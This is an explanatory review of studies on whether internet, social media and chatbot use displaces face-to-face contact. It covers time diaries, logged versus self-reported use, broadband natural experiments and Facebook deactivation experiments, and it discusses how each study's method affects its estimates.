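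| Went online in | Surveyed in 1996 | Surveyed in 1998 | Surveyed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| 1997 | – | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1999 | – | – | 1 year |

If inexperience causes the harm, each new group of users should suffer in its first year online. If the internet of 1995 was the problem, people who first went online in 1997 should do better in their first year than the 1995 group did. Researchers could also compare beginners with experienced users in the same year, which holds the state of the internet constant.

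Such comparisons can still mislead if people who join late differ from those who join early, which is called a cohort effect. In *The Internet, 1995-2000*, Katz, Rice and Aspden grouped internet users by the year they started and compared the groups' demographics. Demographic comparisons can reveal differences in age or income, but not necessarily in shyness. A lottery to decide which families got access first would deal with that problem.

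The computer and television buyers were the HomeNet team's closest equivalent to a second cohort. Many had only recently bought a computer, yet heavier internet use was generally associated with better outcomes in this group. This is evidence against inexperience as the main cause of the earlier harm. Kiesler and colleagues therefore thought that changes in the internet probably mattered more than differences between the two samples. But the original sample had more teenagers, minority households and computer novices. The buyers had also chosen to spend money on a computer or a television, whereas the HomeNet families had accepted an offer from a university.

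Another team ran a similar study, HomeNetToo, with poorer families. *The Social Impact of Internet Use*, by Jackson, von Eye and Biocca, reports that the researchers gave internet access to 117 low-income adults in a Midwestern city and logged their use, which averaged 43 minutes a day. They found that internet use affected none of their ten measures of social involvement or six measures of well-being.

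The sample of 117 people was too small to rule out modest effects. By a rough calculation, a standardised effect would have to be about 0.18 to be distinguishable from chance, twice the face-to-face effect in the buyers' study.

HomeNetToo participants sent only about three emails a week. *The Impact of Internet use*, a longer account of the project, suggests that they had few people to write to because their friends and relatives were probably offline too. The original HomeNet families also had few friends online, so having few people to write to cannot by itself explain why they were harmed and the HomeNetToo participants were not. It could still be part of the explanation if the harm came from talking a lot with other people online, which the HomeNetToo participants hardly did.

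A larger study supports the idea that the effects of internet use depend on who people talk to. Kraut and Burke describe a survey that followed 922 people from a national sample for a year, starting in late 2000. Depression rose with overall internet use, as in the first HomeNet study, so the harm had not disappeared for everyone as the internet improved. But people who communicated more with friends and family online became less depressed, while those who talked more to strangers became more depressed. This second increase was largest among people who had started with good support offline. They may have been giving up time with close friends, although the survey could not show this directly.

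These findings make it more plausible that the HomeNet families benefited when their friends came online. They are harder to apply to chatbots, since a friend starting to use a chatbot does not in itself give someone a new way to reach that friend.

### A control group that went online anyway

The team designed the buyers' study as an experiment, randomly offering free internet service to half of the households that had bought a computer and $225 to the other half. After six months, 94% of the first group was online, but so was 84% of the control group. The researchers therefore abandoned the experiment, combined the two groups, and relied on differences in how much people chose to use the internet.

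An intention-to-treat comparison would still have been fair, but not very informative. Suppose being online gives a person 10 extra minutes of human contact a day. In the group with free service, 94% of people get those minutes, so the group average rises by 9.4 minutes. In the control group, 84% get them, so the average rises by 8.4. The difference between the groups is one minute, a tenth of the true effect. A harmful effect of 10 lost minutes would likewise look like a loss of one.

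Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many people, because the random error in a group's average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. In general, if the groups differ in access by a fraction *g*, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/*g*².

The table shows the calculation for the invented effect of 10 minutes, assuming that daily contact has a standard deviation of 60 minutes and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. The middle row uses the television buyers, of whom only 28% were online after six months, as an example of a less contaminated control group. They could not have been the actual control group, because people who buy televisions may differ from people who buy computers.

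| Online in treated group | Online in control group | Measurable difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 minutes | 565 |
| 94% | 28% | 6.6 minutes | 1,300 |
| 94% | 84% | 1 minute | 56,500 |

Dividing the one-minute difference by the 10-percentage-point gap in access would, on average, give the true effect of 10 minutes. It would also make the random error 10 times larger, so a small study still could not detect the effect reliably. The experiment might have been somewhat more informative than the last row suggests if many people in the control group went online late in the six months, or if free service led people to spend more hours online. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much both groups used the internet throughout the study.

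A study that randomly gives people access to a chatbot has the same problem if the control group can easily get one too. Paying controls not to use chatbots would help, although Kraut and Burke doubt that many people would agree to give up something as widespread as the internet for long. Researchers should at least record what the control group uses. Without such records, the HomeNet team might have found no difference between the groups and wrongly concluded that the internet had no effect.

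## Time diaries against survey estimates in the internet debate

HomeNet covered only a few hundred people in and around Pittsburgh, but a national study soon seemed to confirm its early results. For *Internet and Society*, Nie and Erbring (2000) surveyed 4,113 American adults in December 1999 and asked those already online how their use of time had changed. Among people online for less than an hour a week, 4% reported spending less time with family and friends, compared with 15% of those online for more than ten hours.

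Norman Nie, a political scientist at Stanford, said that the more hours people used the internet, "the less time they spend with real human beings" (Stanford News Service's *Study offers early look at how Internet is changing daily life* (2000)). But even among the heaviest users, 85% did not report such a loss. The published charts left out anyone who had gained time with friends, so readers could not calculate the net change. More people reported talking less on the telephone, up to 27% of the heaviest users. Nie and Erbring pointed out that some of them may have switched to email, and others may have had only one telephone line, which the internet connection tied up.

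In *Web-use and Net-nerds* (2002), the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny argued that people cannot reliably estimate their own hours, and that differences between users and non-users do not show what happens when someone goes online. Early users might have been less sociable to begin with. This second objection does not quite fit Nie and Erbring's survey, which asked users about changes in their own lives. It does apply to their comparison of light and heavy users, because people whose social lives were shrinking anyway might have spent more time online.

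### How a time diary works

Most people don't keep track of their hours with friends, so to answer a survey question about last week they have to recall each occasion, guess how long it lasted, decide whether it counts and add up the times, often while an interviewer waits. Gershuny thought that a survey about the internet would also lead people to exaggerate their time online and perhaps to underestimate their time on everything else.

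People keeping a time diary have an easier task than people estimating their time in a survey. They record what they did that day, in order, and the researchers add up the time. The table shows part of an evening from the diary of Marta, an invented chatbot user.

| Time | Main activity | Also doing | Who was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00–18:40 | Cooking | Asking a chatbot about the recipe | Nobody |
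| 18:40–19:15 | Eating dinner | Talking | Husband |
| 19:15–20:30 | Watching television | Messaging an AI companion | Husband |
| 20:30–21:00 | Talking to the AI companion | – | Nobody |
| 21:00–21:20 | Telephoning her sister | Tidying up | Nobody |

The main activities in a full-day time diary must add up to 24 hours. A respondent who exaggerates her time online has to shorten something else, and gaps or overlaps in the clock times will reveal some mistakes. A survey with separate questions about television, friends and the internet has no such check, so its answers can add up to 30 hours a day.

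Researchers need the last two columns to measure social contact. Without them, Marta's 75 minutes of television would look the same whether she watched alone or with her husband. The "who was there" column leaves out her sister because they spoke by telephone, so researchers have to find calls in the activity columns.

Time diaries differ in what they record. The American Time Use Survey covers one day per person and publishes only the main activity, along with who was present. Gershuny's diaries covered seven days and allowed several activities at once, but did not record who was present.

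A one-day diary is enough for estimating a national average but a poor guide to how one person has changed. If a woman who spends two hours with her mother every Sunday fills in a diary on a Tuesday one year and a Sunday the next, she will seem to have gained two hours of contact a day. Diaries covering seven consecutive days avoid this problem. They also reduce ordinary day-to-day noise to about 38% of its single-day size, if the days vary independently.

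Diaries have errors too. An early version of Wallsten's study of online leisure compared two estimates of American television viewing. The diary-based American Time Use Survey implied about 82 hours a month in 2010, while the audience-research company Nielsen reported about 158 in early 2011. Leaving out people who watched no television raised the diary figure only to about 100. Wallsten could not fully explain the gap, but some of it may be background viewing, which a diary of main activities leaves out.

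### The cost of seven days, three times over

Gershuny's data came from Home-on-Line, a British panel study that asked the same people to keep a week-long diary in 1999, 2000 and 2001. The researchers recruited extra households with computers so that these made up half the sample.

In the first year, 57% of the people approached answered the questionnaire, and just over 62% of those completed a diary, or about 35 of every 100 people approached. Only 66% of the first year's respondents answered the questionnaire again in the second year, and not all of them kept another diary, so the team had to recruit a fresh sample to make up the shortfall.

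Low response matters most if the people who drop out spend their time differently from those who stay. Busy people may be more likely to drop out, because they have the least time to keep a diary. Gershuny tested this by comparing the questionnaire answers of people who completed a diary with those of people who did not. In 1999, employed people without diaries reported 37.9 hours of paid work and 11.2 hours of housework a week, against 36.7 and 11.5 for those with diaries. Gershuny had just criticised survey estimates like these, but they can still show a difference between the groups if both misjudge their hours in the same way.

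People who did not keep diaries went out slightly more. About 17% of them went to the cinema in a given week, against 14% of diarists, and 50% ate out, against 47%. The working paper has identical leisure figures for 1999 and 2000, so one set may be a copying error.

The test eases concern about busyness, but it could not include the 43% who never answered the questionnaire. It also does not show whether people who dropped out later had changed in other ways. For example, someone going through a divorce might stop keeping a diary, spend more time online and see fewer friends, and the panel would miss these changes.

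### Before and after going online

Web users in the British diaries spent 58 minutes a day going out, including travel and time at restaurants and cinemas, compared with 49 minutes for non-users. They spent 46 minutes visiting friends or having them round, compared with 54 for non-users. Together, these activities took up 104 minutes for users and 103 for non-users. The difference in television viewing was much larger, at 135 minutes for users and 163 for non-users.

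These figures still compare different people. Users, for example, did more paid work and study and were more often men. Male users and non-users spent about the same time going out and visiting. Female users went out for 16 minutes more than female non-users and visited for 11 minutes less, which made Gershuny suspect that the two groups were different sorts of women.

The panel also allowed a comparison of the same people a year or two apart. The table shows their average minutes a day in the earlier and later diaries, with travel excluded from going out.

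| Group | Pairs of diaries | Web and email | Going out | Visits | Television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never online | 622 | 0 → 0 | 34 → 35 | 54 → 51 | 167 → 169 |
| Went online | 116 | 0 → 18 | 30 → 39 | 44 → 47 | 157 → 142 |
| Stayed online | 79 | 21 → 29 | 38 → 39 | 46 → 38 | 133 → 129 |
| Stopped | 42 | 15 → 0 | 40 → 36 | 49 → 52 | 146 → 153 |

People who went online gained 12 minutes of going out and visiting, while people who never went online lost 2. If the first group would also have lost 2 minutes without the internet, 18 minutes online added 14 minutes of social activity, a displacement ratio of about −0.78.

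That is too large to be plausible. The new users started with 74 minutes of social activity, against 88 for people who stayed offline, and both groups ended at 86. The new users' gain may be regression to the mean, if they had gone online after an unusually quiet year. Gershuny himself suggested that they might have been "opening out to the world", which would have led them both to use the internet more and to go out more. The results for people who stayed online don't support a large benefit either. They spent 8 more minutes online and 7 fewer on social activity, although in a group this small that could easily be chance.

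Gershuny's main model used all four groups and related changes in one activity to changes in others:

change in going out = constant + *a* × change in internet time + *b* × change in paid work + *c* × change in unpaid work + other computer use

Subtracting the earlier diary from the later one removes the effect of anything about a person that stayed the same, such as shyness. As in any panel study, other changes in a person's life could still bias the estimate, although the model adjusts for changes in working hours.

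Each extra minute online was associated with 0.23 more minutes of going out and 0.20 fewer of visiting, a net gain of about two seconds, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. It was also associated with 0.43 fewer minutes of television, and that estimate was clearly different from zero. For women alone, the estimates were 0.51 more minutes of going out and 0.46 fewer of visiting, and only the increase in going out was statistically significant.

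The panel design was not the main reason the loss of sociability disappeared. When Gershuny used a similar model to compare different people, each extra minute online was already associated with 0.16 more minutes of going out and 0.22 fewer minutes of visiting. Following the same people over time barely changed the estimate for visiting. In both models, more time online went with less visiting and more going out, so a survey that covered only visiting could have suggested displacement, and one that covered only going out could have suggested complementarity.

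Nie and Erbring had asked about family as well as friends, but Gershuny could not have seen a loss of family company at home, because the British diaries did not record who was present there. New users watched 15 fewer minutes of television a day. If they used to watch with their families and now sat alone at a computer, they had lost company that neither "going out" nor "visits" would capture. The 1965 television diaries could have shown this loss because they recorded who was present.

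Anderson and Tracey (2002), in *Digital Living*, also found little significant change in British time use linked to the internet. Anderson worked on Home-on-Line too, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

Gershuny suggested that people went out more because the internet made outings easier to arrange. They could look up film times, book a table and email friends. Online shopping could also free time for friends. He called this speculation because the diaries did not record what people did online. A similar effect is more plausible for general-purpose assistants, which can help people plan a dinner with friends, than for companion chatbots that people use instead of seeing friends.

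### A diary study that found a loss

Nie and colleagues responded with their own diary data, finding that internet use at home was associated with much less time with friends and family. Internet use at work was associated with less time with colleagues, but was only weakly related to time with friends and family. The association with less family time was also stronger at weekends than on weekdays.

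Some of the same-day trade-off between internet use and time with friends may be displacement, but a diary can show this trade-off even when the internet has displaced no contact. Suppose Priya has two free hours every evening. Before she had the internet, she spent three evenings a week with friends and four watching television. Now she spends three with friends and four online. Her diary would show no time with friends on the evenings she is online, but she still sees them for six hours a week.

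Her diary nevertheless shows two hours with friends on every evening she stays offline and none on the others. A researcher who collected one-day diaries from many people like Priya would find that each extra minute online went with one less minute with friends. This would show how they divide their evenings, but not what the internet replaced.

The same arithmetic helps explain the differences by place and day. An hour online in the office cannot replace an hour with the family if the family is at home, and people have more family time to lose at weekends. Real displacement would also be greatest at those times, so the pattern does not settle whether the displacement is real. Researchers could tell from weekly totals that Priya sees her friends as much as before if they also had a diary from before she went online.

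A later study by Nie's group found that an hour online reduced face-to-face contact with friends, co-workers and family by 23.5 minutes, television by 10 and sleep by 8.5, according to The New York Times' *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing*. ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time* described all 23.5 minutes as time lost with family. It also reported that the average user spent three hours a day online and so had 70 minutes less with family. That calculation assumes that the whole association is causal and that the third hour online reduces family time as much as the first.

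In *Time on the Internet at home, loneliness, and life satisfaction*, Stepanikova, Nie and He (2010) used diaries from American adults in 2004 and 2005 to study how people felt. People who spent more time browsing the web at home were lonelier. This could also be because loneliness led people to browse more.

### Minutes lost for each minute online

The American Time Use Survey offered a much larger set of diaries. John Robinson, who had worked on the 1965 television diaries, used the surveys from 2003 to 2007 for the comparison mentioned earlier, which found hardly any difference between internet users and non-users. Wallsten instead estimated that people lost 0.05 of a minute of socialising for each extra minute of online leisure.

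The two results are easier to reconcile when converted into daily time. Americans averaged about 13 minutes of online leisure a day in 2011, so losing 0.05 minutes of socialising per minute online comes to about 40 seconds a day. People who went online on the day of their diary averaged about 100 minutes and would have lost only five minutes of socialising, a difference that a simple comparison of users and non-users could easily miss.

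A rough calculation suggests that online leisure did not take a disproportionate amount of time from socialising. Socialising took up about 40 of the 875 minutes a day that Americans had left after sleep and personal care. If an extra minute online displaced every activity in those 875 minutes in proportion to its length, socialising would lose about 0.045 of a minute, close to Wallsten's estimate.

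Differences between age groups fit the same idea, since people seem to lose the most time from whatever activity fills their day. Each minute online was associated with 0.30 fewer minutes of education among people aged 15 to 19, and 0.38 fewer minutes of work among people in their thirties. Among those aged 70 and over, it was associated with 0.47 fewer minutes of other leisure and hardly any less work.

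This may also explain much of the gap between Wallsten's estimate and that of Nie's group, which was 23.5 minutes lost per hour online, or 0.39 of a minute per minute. Wallsten counted only time when socialising was the main activity, while Nie's group included face-to-face contact with family and co-workers. If time online came evenly from the whole waking day, someone who spends 6 of 16 waking hours with other people would lose 0.375 of a minute with them for each minute online.

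| Source | Contact measured | Comparison | Minutes lost per minute online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershuny | Going out and visits | Different people | 0.06 |
| Gershuny | Going out and visits | Same people over time | −0.03 |
| Wallsten | Socialising as the main activity | Different people | 0.05 |
| The New York Times | Face-to-face contact with friends, co-workers and family | Not given in the report | 0.39 |

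None of these figures is a true displacement ratio, because nobody randomised access to the internet. In a comparison of different people, for example, a worker with a day off has more time both to go online and to see friends, which would hide some displacement. Priya's evenings produce the opposite error, exaggerating displacement, and it is hard to know which error is larger.

Forman (2015), in *Comment on "What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?"*, suggested following groups over time when the survey does not follow individuals. For instance, researchers could track the average time use recorded in the diaries of women born in the 1970s, and see whether socialising fell most in the groups whose internet use rose most. This would remove fixed differences between the groups, but not the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

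The survey's category of "computer use for leisure" also missed most internet use, because the survey counted email, games and online video under other headings. Forman cited an estimate of 13.8 hours a week online at home, or nearly two hours a day, compared with 13 minutes in Wallsten's data. If email brings people together and browsing does not, estimates based on those 13 minutes cannot represent internet use as a whole.

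The estimates also depend on the statistical model. In the 2011 version of the study, Wallsten reported 0.14 fewer minutes of socialising for each minute online, almost three times the later figure. That version used a tobit model, which is designed for data with many zeros. A tobit coefficient describes an underlying inclination to do something, and converting it to minutes means multiplying it by roughly the share of people who do that activity on a given day. If that share is 40% for socialising, 0.14 becomes about 0.056. This probably accounts for most of the revision, since the estimate for all other leisure, which almost everyone has every day, barely changed.

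### Recording a chatbot in a diary

Diaries suited the early home internet because people sat down to use it. In family diaries from 2001 published by Elon University, average web sessions ranged from 15 minutes for news to 43 minutes for work. Chatbot sessions can be much shorter. Someone who asks ten two-minute questions during the day has used a chatbot for 20 minutes, but may not write down any of them.

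Errors are larger when people use chatbots while doing something else. Suppose that on the evening in the table, Marta spent 5 minutes asking about the recipe, 20 minutes messaging her AI companion during the television programme and 30 minutes talking to it afterwards. Her true total is 55 minutes. A diary that records only main activities would give 30. Counting every period in which she used a chatbot at all would give 145, because it includes all the time she spent cooking and watching television.

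How researchers count chatbot time changes the displacement ratio even if they measure human contact perfectly. If access to chatbots reduced Marta's human contact by 5 minutes that day, the ratio would be 0.17 using main activities, 0.09 using her true total and 0.03 using whole periods. Timestamped records from the app would solve this problem. Researchers could match them to the diary by clock time, using the records to count chatbot minutes and the diary to see what else Marta was doing and with whom.

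Researchers must next decide how to classify each activity. The American survey generally classified what people did, not the tool they used, so reading a book counted as reading whether on paper or on a screen. By the same rule, Marta's recipe question would count as cooking, and using a chatbot to draft a report would count as work. This is sensible for measuring how much people cook or work, but it leaves no record of the chatbot. A study of displacement should record the tool and the purpose separately, because 30 minutes of help with a tax return and 30 minutes of comfort may replace different things.

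Conversation with an AI companion is harder to classify. The American survey counted text messages as telephone calls. If Marta writes that she was "texting" and does not say with whom, a coder could record half an hour with an AI companion as contact with a friend.

Marta may also feel that she had company, and might put the companion's name in the "who was there" column. Researchers should keep that column for people. Suppose she used to talk to her husband from 20:30 to 21:00. If researchers count the companion as company, her recorded contact stays the same, and they miss the displacement they set out to find. They could ask separately whether she felt accompanied, since her answer may help explain her loneliness score.

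The 75 minutes she spent watching television with her husband need similar care. He was there the whole time, but for 20 minutes she was writing to another person or a chatbot. Researchers could report time together both with and without those minutes. If only the second figure fell, it would mean that the couple spent as much time in the same room but paid each other less attention.

Collecting such diaries may be easier than it was for Gershuny's team. *MyTimeUse* (2022) describes an online diary that researchers have used to follow two groups over time, one of graduate students and one of American residents recruited online. Seven days of entries would still be a lot to ask, and one study in which people gave up ChatGPT used daily questionnaires instead. As a compromise, researchers could give everyone a short daily questionnaire and ask a random subset to also keep a full diary for a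 week before and a week after access changes. Comparing the two could show how inaccurate the questionnaire answers are, and whether the error differs between people with and without the chatbot.

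## Social media: logged use, rollouts and deactivation experiments

By the mid-2000s, many people went online mainly to talk to friends they also saw in person. Time online could therefore be human contact, and it could lead to more if the friends used it to arrange a meeting.

Valkenburg and Peter (2009), in *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents*, attribute the shift to more people having friends online and to newer tools, such as instant messaging, that connected people who already knew each other. The same two changes may have helped the HomeNet families. Only 11% of the adolescents in one early Israeli study had been online, and the public chat rooms of the 1990s had mostly connected strangers.

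### Talking to friends and talking to strangers

In *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, Valkenburg and Peter (2007) used data from 1,210 Dutch internet users aged 10 to 17 to test whether talking online reduced the time teenagers spent with existing friends (the displacement hypothesis) or increased it (the "stimulation" hypothesis, a form of complementarity). Under both hypotheses, more time with friends leads to better friendships, which lead to greater satisfaction with life.

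Instant messaging fitted the stimulation hypothesis. Teenagers who messaged more also met their friends more often (β = .15), while use of public chat rooms was unrelated to meeting friends (β = .02). This is likely because teenagers talked to existing friends more on instant messaging than in chat rooms. Of those surveyed, 91% said they often or always used instant messaging for this, but only 37% said so of chat rooms.

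The association was small. By a rough calculation, an extra hour of messaging a day went with a rise of 0.08 on a nine-point scale of how often teenagers saw their friends. The contrast with chat rooms is also uncertain. Teenagers averaged only 12 minutes a day in chat rooms, compared with over two hours on instant messaging, so the chat estimate was imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about −0.06 to 0.12 per hour, which includes the messaging estimate.

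Messaging had no direct correlation with life satisfaction, so a survey that measured only those two variables would not have shown the link with friends. In a companion survey of 816 adolescents, *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being* (2007), online communication was initially associated with lower well-being. That association disappeared once Valkenburg and Peter accounted for how close the teenagers were to their friends and how much they talked to strangers.

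Selection could explain all of these results, because sociable teenagers probably both message more and go out more. Panel studies offer somewhat better evidence. In a German study described by Hall and colleagues, people who communicated more on social networking sites had more face-to-face contact six months later. In an American panel, people who had adopted social media by 2009 had less direct contact with others in 2011, though they had not in 2009 or 2010. Hall and colleagues think the 2011 result was probably a fluke.

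Social media has changed again since then, as apps such as TikTok show users a stream of videos chosen by an algorithm. Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, collected daily questionnaires from 479 Dutch adolescents over 100 days. Using TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was associated with lower happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive associations or none. This resembles the earlier contrast between messaging and other uses, but the questionnaires measured how close adolescents felt to their friends, not how much time they spent with them.

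### Reported use and logged use

Most of these studies relied on self-reported use. HomeNet's second study gave an early indication of how inaccurate such reports can be. Kiesler and colleagues compared participants' reports with the number of sessions recorded on the server and found correlations of .55 at one survey and .42 at the next. Part of the mismatch may be because session counts don't measure how long each session lasted.

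Later studies found even weaker agreement. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons of reported and logged media use from 44 studies and found an average correlation of .38. The average report came within 5% of the average log in only 3 of 49 comparisons. The other 46 split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers cannot correct the error by subtracting a standard amount from everyone's answer.

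If the errors are random, they weaken any real association. If the true correlation between social media use and time with friends is −0.20, a survey will find a correlation of about −0.20 multiplied by the correlation between reported and true use. The table shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the association at the usual 5% threshold, if logged use is taken as true use.

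| Correlation of reported with logged use | Correlation the survey finds | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.20 | 190 |
| .55 | −0.11 | 650 |
| .42 | −0.08 | 1,110 |
| .38 | −0.08 | 1,360 |

Random error in self-reported use shrinks estimates of minutes lost per minute of use even more, because it multiplies them by the square of the correlation between self-reported and logged use. At a correlation of .38, a real loss of 0.20 minutes of contact for each minute online would look like a loss of about 0.03, so a survey could make substantial displacement look trivial.

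Errors that depend on mood can instead create an association where none exists. Suppose 100 people all spend an hour a day on social media, and half of them are feeling low. Those who feel fine report their hour correctly, while those who feel low worry about their phones and report 90 minutes. In the survey, heavy users will seem unhappier, although everyone's use was the same. If low mood also leads people to underestimate how often they see friends, the survey results will also make social media seem to displace time with friends.

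Sewall, Bear and colleagues found signs of this kind of error among 325 iPhone users, whose estimates of their social media use were wrong by an average of 12.2 hours a week. Estimated use consistently correlated more strongly with depression, loneliness and life satisfaction than the use their phones recorded. Purely random errors should have weakened those correlations.

*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) found a similar discrepancy among 495 American adolescents with Android phones. The social media use they recalled from the past year was associated with symptoms such as anxiety and withdrawal, but their logged use was not. Parents rated the symptoms, so the adolescents did not report both measures themselves, though their mood could still have affected how much use they remembered. The association with recalled use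 was tiny (β = .05), and the log covered only three weeks.

The adolescents reported their social media use more accurately for recent periods. Their reports correlated .64 with the logs when they described the three weeks the logs covered, and .50 when they described the past year. Accuracy can also differ between groups. *Agreement between self-reported and objectively measured smartphone use among adolescents and adults* gives an agreement score for total daily phone use of .65 for adolescents and .18 for adults, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wenz et al. (2024), in *Measuring Smartphone Use*, found that the mismatch varied with age, gender and education, which could distort comparisons between those groups.

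Logs can also be incomplete, because they miss use on devices they don't track. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes a study by Junco in which 49 students reported 145 minutes of Facebook a day, while software on their computers recorded 26. The software did not track their phones, so the students' reports may have been more accurate than they seemed. Similarly, the American adolescents' reports of gaming were unrelated to their phone logs, but they said only a third of their gaming took place on phones.

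### Many analyses of the same answers

Even with accurate measurements, researchers must choose which questions to combine and what to adjust for. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used three surveys of American and British adolescents, with 355,358 participants in total, to show how much these choices matter. Orben also presents the analysis in *Improving Transparency*.

Britain's Millennium Cohort Study had five questions about technology and six about how happy adolescents were with things such as their school, friends and family. A researcher could use any one of the technology questions or average any combination of them, which gives 31 options. The six happiness questions give 63 options in the same way, so there are 31 × 63 = 1,953 possible analyses. The choice of whether to adjust for family background doubles that number, and the survey's many other questions about well-being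 allow still more.

Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which involves listing every defensible analysis, running them all (or a large sample if there are too many) and reporting the full range of results. Depending on the analysis, a researcher could have found a negative association between technology use and well-being, a positive one or none. The typical association was negative but small, and technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being (a correlation of about −0.06).

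Large samples make it easy to mistake such results for important ones. With 100,000 people, a correlation of 0.006 passes the usual test of statistical significance. Researchers collecting new data on chatbots can limit the problem by publishing their choice of questions and analysis before they see the answers, although that would not deal with selection.

### Broadband in Germany and Britain

Economists found two places where chance, more than choice, decided who could get fast internet. Stefan Bauernschuster, Oliver Falck and Ludger Woessmann (2014) studied one of them, East Germany, in *Surfing Alone?*. In the 1990s, the state telephone company laid fibre-optic lines in some areas, believing them to be the technology of the future. The lines turned out to be incompatible with DSL, the standard form of broadband, so many households could not get it for years. People choosing a home in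 the 1990s could not have anticipated this.

The researchers combined maps of the network with a long-running German household survey. They also compared the same people before and after they got broadband. Neither method gave any evidence that broadband reduced people's social or civic activities, and some activities increased, including children's social activities outside school.

In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Andrea Geraci and colleagues (2022) followed people in Britain from 1997 to 2017 and found that fast internet reduced their involvement in civic and political life. Broadband there ran over old telephone lines and slowed sharply with distance from the local exchange, so two households in the same town could have very different connections because of where telephone engineers had put the exchange decades earlier.

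The studies may disagree partly because they emphasise different activities. A person can stop attending party meetings and still see friends every week. Organisations may also be more vulnerable to small losses of members' time, as in Java. But this cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the German study also covered civic activities and found no decline.

The difference in dates is a more promising explanation. The German evidence comes from the 2000s, while the British data continue until 2017, by which time people were using fast connections to stream films and scroll through social media. If these later uses caused the harm, most of the British decline should appear in the later years. An equally large decline before 2008 would count against this explanation.

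It is also possible that speed matters more than access. Email and text messages work on a slow connection but video needs a fast one, so extra speed may mainly add entertainment. This would fit the British results, but many East Germans without DSL could still use slow dial-up, so the German study also largely compared fast and slow internet.

Finally, some of the disagreement could be statistical. The East German comparison relied on a limited number of households in the affected areas, so it could have missed a small decline. Differences between the two countries could also matter, but with only one study in each, nobody can separate those from differences in method.

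### How to pay people to stop

Once almost everyone had the internet, researchers could find few people to give it to, but they could still test the effects of taking part of it away. A deactivation experiment usually begins by asking users for their "willingness to accept", the smallest payment for which they would give up a service for a set period. To discourage exaggeration, researchers can fix the offer in advance or draw it at random. Users do best by answering honestly, because asking for more than the offer gets them nothing and asking for less does not lower the payment.

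The researchers then keep only the people who would accept the offer, and randomly choose which of them to pay for staying away. If they randomised first, people unwilling to give up the service would drop out of the treatment group but stay in the control group. This differential attrition would leave a treatment group of people who cared less about the service, and any difference between the groups' social lives could predate the experiment. Because of the screening, the results do not cover the most attached users.

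Researchers also have to check that people stop using the platform. They can see whether a public profile has disappeared, or inspect the phone's records. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, an experiment that restricted phone use, research assistants helped participants take screenshots of their iPhones' Screen Time page before and after.

Some experiments also pay the control group to stop using social media for a short time, such as a week. Because both groups agree to the same kind of request, they are less likely to drop out at different rates. But the experiment then compares a long break with a short one. If the short break has lasting benefits, the control group will get some of them, and the effect of the longer break will look too small.

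### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. About 61% would accept less than $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned these 1,661 people either to receive $102 for deactivating or to carry on as usual. More than 90% of the treatment group complied, and fewer than 2% of participants missed the final survey, so neither noncompliance nor dropout is a serious concern.

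Deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People also spent less time on other social media and on the internet generally, so they did not simply switch to other apps. They reported spending more time with friends and family, which is evidence that Facebook had been displacing some contact. They also watched more television alone. These changes were reported in standard deviations rather than minutes, so they do not give a displacement ratio.

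Well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations on a measure that combined answers about happiness, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and similar topics. People in the treatment group also used Facebook less after the payments ended, so at least some of them seem to have preferred the change.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2026), a later and much larger study by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The treatment groups deactivated their accounts for all six weeks and the control groups for only the first. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved more in the treatment groups than in the control groups, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

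Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook benefit came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women under 25.

The smaller effect on mood is unsurprising, since the control group had also taken a break. The pandemic may have mattered too, because people who left Facebook in the autumn of 2020 had fewer opportunities to spend the extra time with friends. But the study measured emotional state, so it cannot show whether they saw more or less of other people.

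### What abstainers wrote in their diaries

Hall and colleagues measured time with others more directly. They randomly assigned daily social media users to carry on as usual or to give up Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and Twitter for one, two, three or four weeks. Each day for 28 days, participants divided 16 waking hours among 19 activities. They did this in four-hour blocks, and the times in each block had to total four hours.

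Participants spent an average of 113 minutes with close friends and family on days when they could use social media and 108 on days when they could not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without social media, they also spent less time socialising at work or school, 22 minutes instead of 29. The roughly 72 minutes a day they had spent on social media seem to have gone mostly to work (up 34 minutes), childcare, housework and browsing the rest of the internet.

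For close friends and family, these figures imply a displacement ratio of (108 − 113) ÷ 72, or about −0.07, which would be slight complementarity. The margin of error is large. Treating every diary day as independent evidence gives a range of about −0.18 to 0.04, and the real range is wider because each person filled in many days.

The experiment also lost much of the protection that randomisation gives, because only 135 of the 232 participants remained in the analysis. The researchers removed 31 people for failing to abstain, and others for completing too few diaries or failing attention checks. They also dropped individual days on which participants had not followed their instructions. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept the people who broke the rules, who may have had the most to lose socially.

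The published average times for activities other than social media add up to more than 16 hours a day, including over an hour and a half at church. Some entries must be misprints, though the reported difference in time with friends matches the averages given for it.

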